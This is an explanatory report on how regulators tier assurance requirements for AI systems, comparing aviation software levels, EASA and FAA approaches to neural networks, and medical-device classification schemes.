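# Risk-tiered assurance requirements for AI systems across sectors and regulators

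## What an assurance level is and what a tier scheme has to decide

An assurance level is a step on a scale that sets how much evidence and independent checking a system needs before people may rely on it. Regulators use these scales because checking is slow and expensive, and a coffee machine needs less of it than an aircraft. Aviation authorities grade software by what its failure could do to the flight, medical regulators sort devices into classes, engineers of industrial plant work to integrity levels, and the European Union's AI Act sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems into risk categories. The steps may be called levels, classes, categories or tiers, but in every scheme the developer has to show more when more can go wrong.

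AI makes it harder to decide who should set an assurance level and what the level should apply to. A company can train one model and sell it for use in cars, hospitals and shops, which are overseen by different regulators with different scales. It is still disputed how those regulators should set levels for such a model, and whether they should accept a level that another regulator has granted.

### Assurance and risk

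Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary from three international standards bodies, similarly defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence in a claim. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of some property, under stated conditions and for a stated time. For example, "the sensor stops the door within half a second of contact, indoors, for ten years" is a claim in this sense, but "the door sensor is reliable" is not, because it states no limit, conditions or time.

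*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition taken from an international guide on product safety. Assurance, by contrast, concerns how well founded anyone's confidence about that probability and severity is. Suppose two door sensors are each estimated to fail once in a million cycles, but one estimate comes from ten years of maintenance records and the other from a sales brochure. The estimated risk is the same, but the maintenance records provide more assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE add that work to reduce uncertainty can be worth its cost even when the estimate doesn't change, because it gives decision-makers a better basis for their decision.

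*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. Higher levels mean greater confidence in the auditor's finding, so an auditor may conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

A tier scheme requires stronger evidence for systems that pose greater risk. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, people want stronger grounds for depending on a system the more they depend on it.

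Definitions of AI assurance differ on whether it includes managing risk. MITRE, a US research organisation, defines it as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk over a system's life. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a review of about 50 frameworks and reports for MITRE, found many definitions that contradicted one another and some frameworks that used terms without defining them. If assurance includes managing risk, a "high-assurance" system might be one that engineers have made safer, or merely one that inspectors have examined for longer. A regulator who wants to accept another regulator's assurance level needs to know which.

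### The four parts of a tier scheme

Any tier scheme must specify which level a system gets, what that level requires, who checks that the requirements are met, and what happens when the system or its use changes.

The classification rule assigns a system to a level, usually based on how severe the harm could be and how people use the system. The matrix below illustrates such a rule with three levels. Real schemes have more rows and finer definitions.

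| Likelihood of harm | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times in the system's life | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| About once in the system's life | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Conceivable, though nobody expects it | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |

For example, a motorised warehouse door might have a sensor that stops it when someone is in the way. The door could break an arm, which is a serious injury, and the manufacturer estimates that without the sensor this would happen about once in the door's life. In the table, that severity and likelihood give level 2. A heavier door that could kill someone, at the same likelihood, gets level 3.

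The manufacturer has to assess the door's risk without the sensor. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish this initial risk, which an analyst estimates before any protective measure, from the residual risk that remains afterwards. If the manufacturer could use the residual risk in the matrix, the sensor would lower the door's level, and with it the amount of evidence required to show that the sensor works.

The likelihood of failure is hard to estimate for software. Engineers can count how often a relay sticks, but a new program has no failure record, and a different program's record cannot be used in its place. Schemes for software therefore often leave out likelihood and use severity alone, or severity together with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide for federal computer systems from the US standards institute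 NIST, is based on a rule that also considers only impact. An agency separately rates the damage from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. The system is assigned the highest of the three ratings, so one high rating makes it a high-impact system even if the other two are low.

Every such rule depends on two descriptions that the developer supplies. The intended use is the product's purpose, users and conditions of use, and classification is based on it. The operating domain is the conditions that engineers designed the system for and have shown it works in. For example, a drone's intended use might be to look for lost walkers, and its operating domain might be open ground in daylight and light wind. If the developer describes either too narrowly, the product can get a lower assurance level than it should.

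Once a system has its level, the scheme has to spell out what the level demands. Several layers of requirements can apply at once:

- A baseline is the set of requirements that every system in a framework must meet, whatever its sector or level. It might include a record of every software version in service.
- A sector profile is what one sector adds to the baseline, or its reading of it. Hospitals might ask for a trial with patients.
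- An overlay is a documented set of additions and changes to a baseline for one technology, setting or mission. One for image recognition might add tests in poor light, in any sector.
- Tailoring means adding, removing or changing requirements for a particular use, with recorded reasons and a named approver.

NIST uses "baseline" a little differently, for three starting sets of security controls, one for each impact level. The same guide has strict rules for tailoring these sets. They rest on assumptions, for instance that a system has several users and is on a network, and some controls may not apply where an assumption fails. An agency may then remove those controls, but it has to account for every control in the set, document why it removed any, and get approval from the responsible officials. Overlays are looser, because a community can derive one by tailoring a baseline or write one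 from scratch, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*.

In a conformity assessment, a developer or an outside body establishes that a system meets its requirements. The UK government describes it as taking place before a product reaches the market and notes that it often includes performance tests. ISO/IEC/IEEE divide the work among separate authorities. One defines the levels and their requirements, an independent one certifies that a system complies, and an approval authority accepts the system. The buyer often gives the approval in a sale between two companies, and a government body or its agent may do so under regulation. A scheme can let developers assess their own systems at the lower levels and require outside assessment only at the upper ones, which saves money but makes the scheme depend heavily on its classification rule.

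A certificate covers the system that the assessor saw, for the use that the developer declared. It doesn't cover a new version, or a new use of an unchanged system. Older schemes could treat such changes as exceptions, but a scheme for AI needs a rule for which changes require the assessor to review the system again.

### Severity, autonomy and depth of checking

Published schemes grade different things but give the results similar names. They may grade the severity of harm if the system is wrong, its autonomy (how much it does without a person), or the depth of checking (how thoroughly assessors examined the system).

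*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for testing AI inside companies, rates autonomy and consequence on separate scales. Autonomy runs from answering questions to acting on other systems with human review afterwards, and consequence runs from internal, reversible errors to regulatory, customer or financial harm. An assistant that drafts letters to regulators is low on autonomy but high on consequence, and the framework does not exempt it from testing on the ground that it only drafts.

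*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) moves highly autonomous systems towards a higher tier than their capability alone would warrant, arguing that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single malfunction or misuse. That is a fair reason to count autonomy as one input, but not to treat it as a measure of risk, because a more autonomous system can be less risky. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a more autonomous deployment with a tested way of reaching a safe state, which may be safer than a less autonomous one that hands over to an unreliable human.

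The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) shows how the blending happens. It has five levels of autonomy and counts the bottom two as low risk, the next two as medium and the top one as high. A tool that suggests drug doses for a doctor to approve could be rated low risk on that measure. The framework also scores twelve dimensions of risk from 1 to 3, averages them, and keeps the highest single score for the final calculation. Keeping the highest score is wise because an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages less than 1.2.

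Depth of checking should be measured on its own scale. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven levels. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023* (2023), the European edition of the standard, lists them from "functionally tested" to "formally verified design and tested". A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but a product with a lower level may still be more secure. Brundage and colleagues propose audit levels that also describe depth of checking. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing a system through its ordinary programming interface. At the highest, they verify continuously and assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Rough cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for an audit at the lowest level to several million dollars a year at the highest, which is why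 nobody proposes the deepest check for every system.

"Level 3" is therefore almost useless unless the reader knows the scale. It could mean that a failure would kill someone, that the system acts alone for hours, or that inspectors spent a year examining it.

### One detector in four products

Suppose a company trains a model to detect people in images and sells identical copies to the makers of a rescue drone, a hospital fall monitor, a car with automatic braking and a shop's security camera.

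| Product | What it does with a detection | Typical conditions | If the model misses a person | If it sees a person who is not there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue drone | Marks the spot on the search team's map | Rough ground or flood water, seen from above | The team passes over a survivor | The team searches empty ground |
| Hospital fall monitor | Calls a nurse when someone is on the floor | Dim rooms, beds and blankets | A patient lies unattended | A nurse makes a wasted trip |
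| Car's automatic braking | Brakes without asking the driver | Roads at speed, day and night, in rain | The car does not brake | The car brakes hard with traffic behind it |
| Shop's security camera | Alerts a guard after closing time | One room with fixed lighting | An intruder goes unnoticed | The guard checks an empty shop |

The detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. An assessor of conventional software can trace a requirement through the design to the code, but no line of code in the detector deals with a patient under a blanket. Touzet and colleagues explain that training fits a model's internal variables to data, so developers have no complete blueprint of its logic and cannot predict its behaviour as well as that of a system whose functions somebody designed. They add that laboratory results are unlikely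 to give certainty about behaviour elsewhere. They are writing about the most advanced models, but a modest image detector is trained in the same kind of way.

Updates are another difficulty. If the carmaker complains about missed pedestrians at night, the developer may retrain the model on more night scenes. The hospital then gets the new version too, and nobody knows without testing it whether it handles blankets better or worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may update AI far more often than makers update other regulated products, and that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail. They report no consensus yet on how large a change should require recertification. Customers who modify the model themselves add to the difficulty, because an evaluation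 of the original does not transfer to the altered copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes this problem for models that others retrain and redistribute.

The detector's multiple uses also make it harder to classify. The developer can measure how often it misses a person, but Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as an input to a risk estimate. The estimate must also account for how an error leads to harm, which here can happen through four different products. The developer knows the model and each customer knows one use, so neither has all the information needed to apply a classification rule. The intended use can also change while the detector stays the same, for example if the shopkeeper adds software that compares detected faces with a list of banned customers.

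Unlike the detector, which does a single task, a general-purpose model such as the large language model behind a chatbot can do many tasks, and other companies build it into products its developer may not know about. Such a model may have no declared use to base a classification on.

There are six competing answers to the problem. Defenders of sector levels would let each regulator keep its own scale, because they think severity only has a clear meaning within a sector. A single cross-sector law would put all four products under one set of risk categories. A third approach sets a common baseline for every AI system and adds sector profiles and overlays. Others would set the level by the mission, so the same drone could face different requirements on a rescue and on a routine survey. A fifth option is to assign the level to the model and its developer, before any of the four customers has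 built anything. The most sceptical would drop fixed levels and ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

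## The case for sector levels: aviation

Aviation is the best example for people who want each sector to keep its own assurance levels. They argue that a level is only as reliable as the judgement of harm it is based on, and that making that judgement requires knowing how aircraft, crews and air traffic control work together.

A small neural network that suggests a more efficient cruising altitude to an airline pilot and one that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft belong near opposite ends of the risk scale. A pilot who gets a poor cruising altitude can ignore it, or at worst burns some extra fuel. A wrong avoidance instruction could steer the aircraft towards the other one, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, and the pilot has only seconds to notice. Recognising this difference requires knowing what happens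 in a cockpit. A scheme that graded AI by its technique or its autonomy would probably put the two on the same level, because both are small neural networks that leave the flying to a human.

Since the early 1980s, aviation authorities have graded airborne software into levels by the harm it could do. An international committee wrote the current standard, DO-178C, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls it the classic example of a jointly written standard that lets regulators recognise each other's approvals.

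Aviation's safety record is weaker evidence for sector levels than it looks, because pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also make flying safe, and nobody can say how much the levels contribute. A level also doesn't help when the hazard assessment behind it is wrong, as Boeing's was for a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. Still, schemes written specifically for AI have no comparable record.

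### From a failure to a level

Classification starts with the aircraft rather than the software. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and rate the result on a five-step scale of "failure conditions". This rating determines how often the failure may occur and which design assurance level (DAL) the software needs.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives | Objectives needing independence |
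|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | At most 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed, or a crew too overloaded to cope | At most 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Injuries or distress, much more work for the crew | At most 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Inconvenience, slightly more work for the crew | At most 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
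| No effect | None on safety | No target | E | 0 | 0 |

*DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design software for certification, gives the level for each failure condition, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives. The independence counts come from DO-178C itself, and the probability targets come from the regulators' advisory material for large aeroplanes.

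A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers reach such figures for hardware by combining parts. If two hydraulic pumps each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. The DAL therefore takes the place of a failure rate. The developer shows how carefully it specified, wrote and checked the software, and the regulator accepts that as grounds for confidence.

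An objective in DO-178C is a result that the developer has to show, by a method of its choice, such as that the source code complies with the requirements. Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, the largest step on the scale. Moving from B to A adds only two, but the number that need independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking, rises by twelve. Much of the extra effort at the top therefore goes into having other people check the same things.

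The levels also differ in the structural coverage they require, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program sounds a horn if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up.

- At level C, the tests must run every statement. One test does it here, with the aircraft low and the wheels up.
- At level B, each decision must also come out both ways, so the developer adds a test in which the horn stays silent.
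- At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests: low with wheels up, high with wheels up, and low with wheels down.
- Level D has no coverage requirement.

Developers of aircraft software derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. If some code never runs, either a test case is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

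### Why the objectives fail for neural networks

DO-178C assumes that one person wrote down what the software should do and that another turned this into code. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explain how a neural network violates both assumptions.

A developer can write a requirement that a network read runway signs, but nobody writes down what a sign looks like in rain, at dusk or half hidden by snow. The network learns this from its training images, so the detailed requirements exist only implicitly, in the data.

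Traceability fails for a related reason, as it did for the person detector. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no particular weight implements the requirement "read signs in rain". *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies the same gap between requirements and lines of code.

Structural coverage also fails, because a network satisfies it too easily. The horn program takes different paths for different inputs, but a typical network runs the same multiplications and additions every time, using every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. A developer could test the network on one clear photograph and report full coverage without learning how it handles faded signs.

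They add that the network installed on the aircraft may differ from the one an engineer trains. Training happens on powerful computers, and fitting the network onto the aircraft's small computer can change its behaviour slightly.

These problems affect some levels more than others. DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing from source code to detailed requirements at level D. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel went through the level D objectives and argued that a machine-learning system can satisfy them despite major incompatibilities with traditional development.

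Level C is harder. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues attempted it for a network that reads airport signs, working through each objective. They applied the testing objectives only to the trained model, because they judged that installing it on the target hardware differed little from installing ordinary software. Elsewhere they relied on architectural mitigation, which is protection provided by the design of the surrounding system. One example is adding a second, differently built network that can expose the first one's errors, but this works only if the two fail on different signs. If both were trained on photographs taken in good weather, they may well fail together in fog.

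### EASA's levels for learned components

EASA's main response is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA can draw on it to set conditions for a particular project.

The paper keeps aviation's assurance levels and adds a separate scale for the role of the human.

| AI Level | Who decides | Who acts |
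|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance to the human | The human, with support from the system | The human |
| 2: human-AI teaming | The human, or the system under the human's direction | The system can act, and the human can override it at any time |
| 3: advanced automation | The system | The system, with remote monitoring (3A) or no human involvement (3B) |

EASA stresses that a system's AI Level is largely independent of its criticality, so a Level 1 system that only assists a human can still be safety-critical. This separation avoids the problem in some general AI frameworks, which blend autonomy with risk. The avoidance network from the beginning of this section could count as Level 1 and still need the evidence required for a catastrophic failure condition. In a later summary for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without interacting with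 a user or contributing to a decision.

Not everyone in aviation accepts the upper part of the AI scale. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings, a position that seems to exclude much of Level 2.

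EASA introduced "learning assurance" to replace the objectives that fail for neural networks. It is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and works on new data. This shifts the focus from the code to the data, the training and the tests of the trained model.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W:

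1. The developer writes requirements for the learned component and defines its operating domain, such as the kinds of airport, weather and light in which it must work.
2. The team collects and labels data that represent this domain, and separates the data for training from the data for the final test.
3. It trains the model, then measures its performance on the test data, its stability and its robustness in adverse conditions.
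4. It converts the finished model into software or hardware for the aircraft and checks that the conversion has done no harm.
5. It repeats the main tests on the converted model and verifies the complete component against the requirements from the first step.

The fifth step repeats the testing to account for differences between the trained network and the one used on the aircraft. Step two is just as important because if test images leak into the training set, the model may have memorised them, and a good score then means very little.

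EASA turns the process into a long table of objectives, with a column for each assurance level. At each level, the developer must satisfy a given objective with independence, must satisfy it without independence, or may decide whether to satisfy it. The table also marks which AI Levels each objective applies to. For example, objectives about negotiating with a human teammate do not apply to a system that only highlights a runway.

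Two objectives that relax at the bottom of the scale concern generalisation, which is how well a model performs on new data. Objective LM-04 is for the developer to give numerical bounds on generalisation, and LM-14 is to check those bounds against the test data. Both apply at DAL C but are at the developer's discretion at DAL D.

Suppose a model misreads 1% of *n* = 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is the measured rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)). For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and the extra term is about 1.5 percentage points. The developer can then claim an error rate below about 2.5%, which is still far above one in a billion. The claim holds only if the test images are independent of one another and resemble what the aircraft will encounter, which is why EASA has so many objectives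 about data.

### The ceiling at level C

EASA doesn't yet accept learned components at every level. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept models trained by supervised learning, where people have labelled the data, only up to DAL C in aircraft. It says there is little operating experience with the guidance and no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is DAL D. EASA names the generalisation bounds as one of the objectives for which methods are too immature there.

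In conventional systems, designers can sometimes give a component a lower DAL because an independent backup would catch its failures. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a learned component, so a manufacturer can't add a conventional monitor to a network that needs DAL A and then submit the network at DAL C.

The ceiling is lower for ground systems. Software for air traffic management has its own software assurance levels (SWAL), from 1 (the highest) to 4. EASA's table puts SWAL 2 in the same column as DAL C, so the two share the same objectives. Yet EASA accepts learned components at DAL C and refuses them at SWAL 2. An air traffic developer could therefore meet the same objectives as an avionics developer and still be refused. EASA may have good reasons to be more cautious about software that handles many aircraft at once, but the paper doesn't give any. Apparent matches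 between the scales of different sectors deserve some suspicion, since even a single regulator treats two levels in the same column differently.

EASA has since published two further proposals. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, from November 2025, would turn much of the approach into formal specifications, partly because Article 108 of the EU's AI Act ties aviation rules to that law. EASA told Halldale that the NPA initially limits the criticality of AI systems and bars those used for safety from learning while in operation, but EASA did not name the highest permitted level. A second NPA is to link the specifications to existing aviation rules.

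Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026 and extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and to symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge). EASA's announcement (2026) mentions no change to the ceiling. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the draft, a system that makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures. If the final text includes such a provision, it will soften the ban on reductions. It would also be a change of principle, since certification has traditionally been based on the consequences of a system's failure, with no credit for accidents it prevents.

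The industry's own standard has a similar ceiling. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a document that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for anything above DAL C or SWAL 2. The draft therefore covers the ground systems that EASA's Issue 02 excludes. It applies only to supervised learning completed before the system enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

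The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites it as still unpublished on 2 October. Papers with worked use cases and supporting information are not due until mid-2027. Aviation has used levels for conventional software for decades, but it does not yet have a finished industry standard for applying them to neural networks.

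### A design that meets the objectives by exhaustive checking

Some engineers are already designing for the levels above the ceiling. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, worked on the kind of network that generates advice for pilots on avoiding other aircraft. The instructions for ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, originally come from a table that lists the right advice for every situation. The full table needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte. A network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

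A method called a Safety Net runs the network on every entry and stores the ones it gets wrong in a small extra table. In flight, the system checks the extra table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. On simplified open-source versions of the problem, the networks were right for an average of 99.65% of entries for horizontal avoidance and 97.77% for vertical avoidance. The extra tables corrected the rest, so the combined system matched the original on every entry. The horizontal system took up less than 5 mebibytes and the vertical one about 223.

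Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach satisfies several of EASA's objectives by construction, including the one on generalisation bounds. A less accurate network only needs a larger extra table. The argument is sound for the entries they checked, but a real aircraft also encounters situations that fall between entries. The full ACAS X problem is also up to four orders of magnitude larger.

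The method also needs a complete table of correct answers to compare with the network's output. Collision avoidance has one because engineers calculated the advice before anyone trained a network. No such table exists for recognizing runway signs or people lying in a field, and networks are used for these tasks because nobody could write the answers down.

### The FAA and the cruise-level network

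The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and write general guidance later, whereas EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves products. In its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA tells applicants to use existing certification processes wherever these work, to begin with less critical functions and to keep models fixed once they are in service. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an issue paper.

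Collins Aerospace replaced a conventional algorithm for suggesting cruising altitudes, which needed a lot of computation, with a compact neural network. The company chose this function as an easy first case. The pilot can always reject the suggestion, and the function is assigned DAL D.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operating domain
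- the training data, how the company had collected and selected them, and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements of an advisory function

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that records the method. That approval covers how to show compliance and does not certify a finished product. The network's small role in a larger system did not lower the requirements it had to meet.

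Bezzecchi and two colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works for Collins, present the case as proof that applicants can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes. Their conclusion is fair for DAL D and agrees with what Dmitriev and colleagues had argued on paper. Regulators can learn little from the case about higher levels, because the objectives that are hardest for neural networks to meet start at level C, and Collins got its approval without having to solve the coverage problem.

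The FAA also disagrees with part of the draft standard. It thinks that ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they end up with. In meetings with industry, it has described six properties that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- precision, meaning how closely the model's output matches the expected output
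- behaviour, both inside the operating domain and outside it
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- the level of statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes a little
- completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

Sensitivity is a good example of what the FAA is looking for. If a 1% change in the aircraft's weight moved the suggested altitude by several thousand feet, a pilot would rightly stop trusting the system. An engineer can check for this by testing the model directly, regardless of the quality of the training records.

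The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a team can follow every step of the W and still produce a model that fails in fog. But an inspector can't interpret a test score without the development records, which show whether the test images were new to the model. EASA also asks for tests of the finished model, so the two regulators differ only in emphasis. Even so, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that two sets of requirements would duplicate manufacturers' certification work and could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They want the authorities to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US-EU safety agreement.

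The two authorities haven't always taken these sides. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to make certification less dependent on particular technologies, in which EASA worked up from existing standards while the FAA began with a few general properties. The preference for standards or projects seems to be a strategic choice that either authority could change, rather than a consequence of aviation's levels.

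### How much of this belongs to aviation

There is a strong case in aviation for letting the sector regulator write the classification rule. The difference between the two altitude networks depends on how long a pilot has to react and what else is in the sky, and a general AI regulator would have to ask an aviation expert about both. The sector regulator can also match its requirements to how people use a system. For instance, EASA suggests that a software tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

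The case for separate requirements is weaker. Most of EASA's objectives for data and training would make as much sense in a hospital or a car factory. Developers in any sector should keep test data apart from training data, measure robustness and check that conversion hasn't changed the model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee behind ED-324 borrowed from work on railways, cars and autonomous systems in general. An opponent of sector levels could fairly ask why each regulator should spend years rewriting these objectives.

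Sector levels also fit badly with models that someone else has built. Under Issue 02, a manufacturer that buys a trained model has to assess the effects of reusing it, confirm that its functions suit the new requirements, analyse the functions it won't use and prepare to deactivate them. That is feasible for the person detector, which does only one thing. A general-purpose language model has too many unused functions to list, and the manufacturer usually can't turn one off without changing the others.

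## The case for sector levels: medical devices

Medicine is the other mature example for defenders of sector levels. Medical regulators grade a device by what it is for, how ill the patient is and what the clinician does with the result, whereas aviation engineers grade by what a failure would do to the aircraft.

A neural network that detects bleeding in CT scans of the head could be used in different ways. One hospital might use it for triage, moving suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list, with a doctor still reading every scan. Another might use the same network to decide which stroke patients can safely have a clot-dissolving drug. If the network missed a bleed, a patient could be given the drug and bleed more. As with aviation's two altitude networks, judging how much the risks of these two uses differ requires knowledge of the sector.

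### Classes and routes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes.

| Class | Examples | What the manufacturer must do | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Bandages, tongue depressors | Follow general controls, such as registering with the FDA, labelling accurately and reporting injuries | Most need no review before sale |
| II | Infusion pumps, most imaging software | Follow general controls and the special controls for that type of device | 510(k) clearance |
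| III | Pacemakers, heart valves | Follow general controls and obtain premarket approval | Premarket approval |

Special controls are requirements for one type of device, such as particular tests or label warnings. Premarket approval is much more demanding, because the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, a manufacturer making a 510(k) submission has to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the device performs as well. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*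 explains that the predicate also establishes the product classification and the special controls. A manufacturer that chooses a predicate is therefore also choosing some of the requirements its device must meet.

A device with no predicate falls into Class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. The manufacturer can request a lower class through the De Novo route by arguing that general and special controls are enough to manage the risk. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in Class I or II and writes any special controls for the new type. Later products can then use the device as a predicate.

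The FDA created the category for triage software this way in 2018, when it authorised a Viz.ai program that alerts specialists to a suspected blocked artery in the brain. The special controls include performance tests on relevant groups of patients and types of scanner. To keep the software from gradually becoming a diagnostic tool, it may not remove scans from the reading list or point to a spot in the image.

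### The IMDRF matrix

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a rule for classifying software that is a medical device in its own right. The rule combines the state of the patient's condition with the significance of the information the software provides.

| State of the patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
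|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. Software "treats or diagnoses" if people will use its output to act immediately or in the near term. It "drives" management if the output guides the next test or treatment, including for triage. It "informs" management if the output only adds to what the clinician knows. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes the four categories as levels of impact on the patient or public health, with IV the highest.

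The matrix works like a sum in which the rows are worth 2, 1 and 0 points from top to bottom and the columns 2, 1 and 0 from left to right. A total of 4 is category IV, 3 is III, 2 is II, and anything lower is I. Software that only informs doctors about a critical condition therefore gets the same category as software that diagnoses a non-serious one. People could reasonably dispute that medical judgement, but the matrix at least makes it visible.

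Neither axis reflects how likely the software is to be wrong or whether it contains a learned component. The category has no legal force until a regulator adopts it. IMDRF (2025) has since built on the matrix with a longer guide to describing software and linking its features to particular risks.

### Software classes and the European rule

Two other scales apply to the same software. IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, has three safety classes based on the worst harm that a failure could contribute to:

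- Class A is for software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury. The developer writes requirements and tests the finished system.
- Class B is for software that could contribute to an injury, but not a serious one. The developer also has to document the architecture and verify the parts and how they fit together.
- Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, and it adds a detailed design for every unit of the software.

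Because new software has no failure records, the standard requires the manufacturer to assume that it will fail. Since a 2015 amendment, however, the manufacturer can consider protection outside the software before assigning the class. A pump's control software may qualify for a lower class if an independent hardware cut-off would stop an overdose. EASA does not allow such credit for items within a learned component in aircraft.

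For a neural network, the detailed design that Class C demands is as hard to write as the detailed requirements in DO-178C.

The European Union has its own device classes, which run from I through IIa and IIb to III. Manufacturers of ordinary Class I devices assess their own devices, while higher classes need an outside assessor called a notified body. Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) assigns software to these classes. According to the regulation and Greenlight Guru's *SaMD classification*, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software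 is in Class I.

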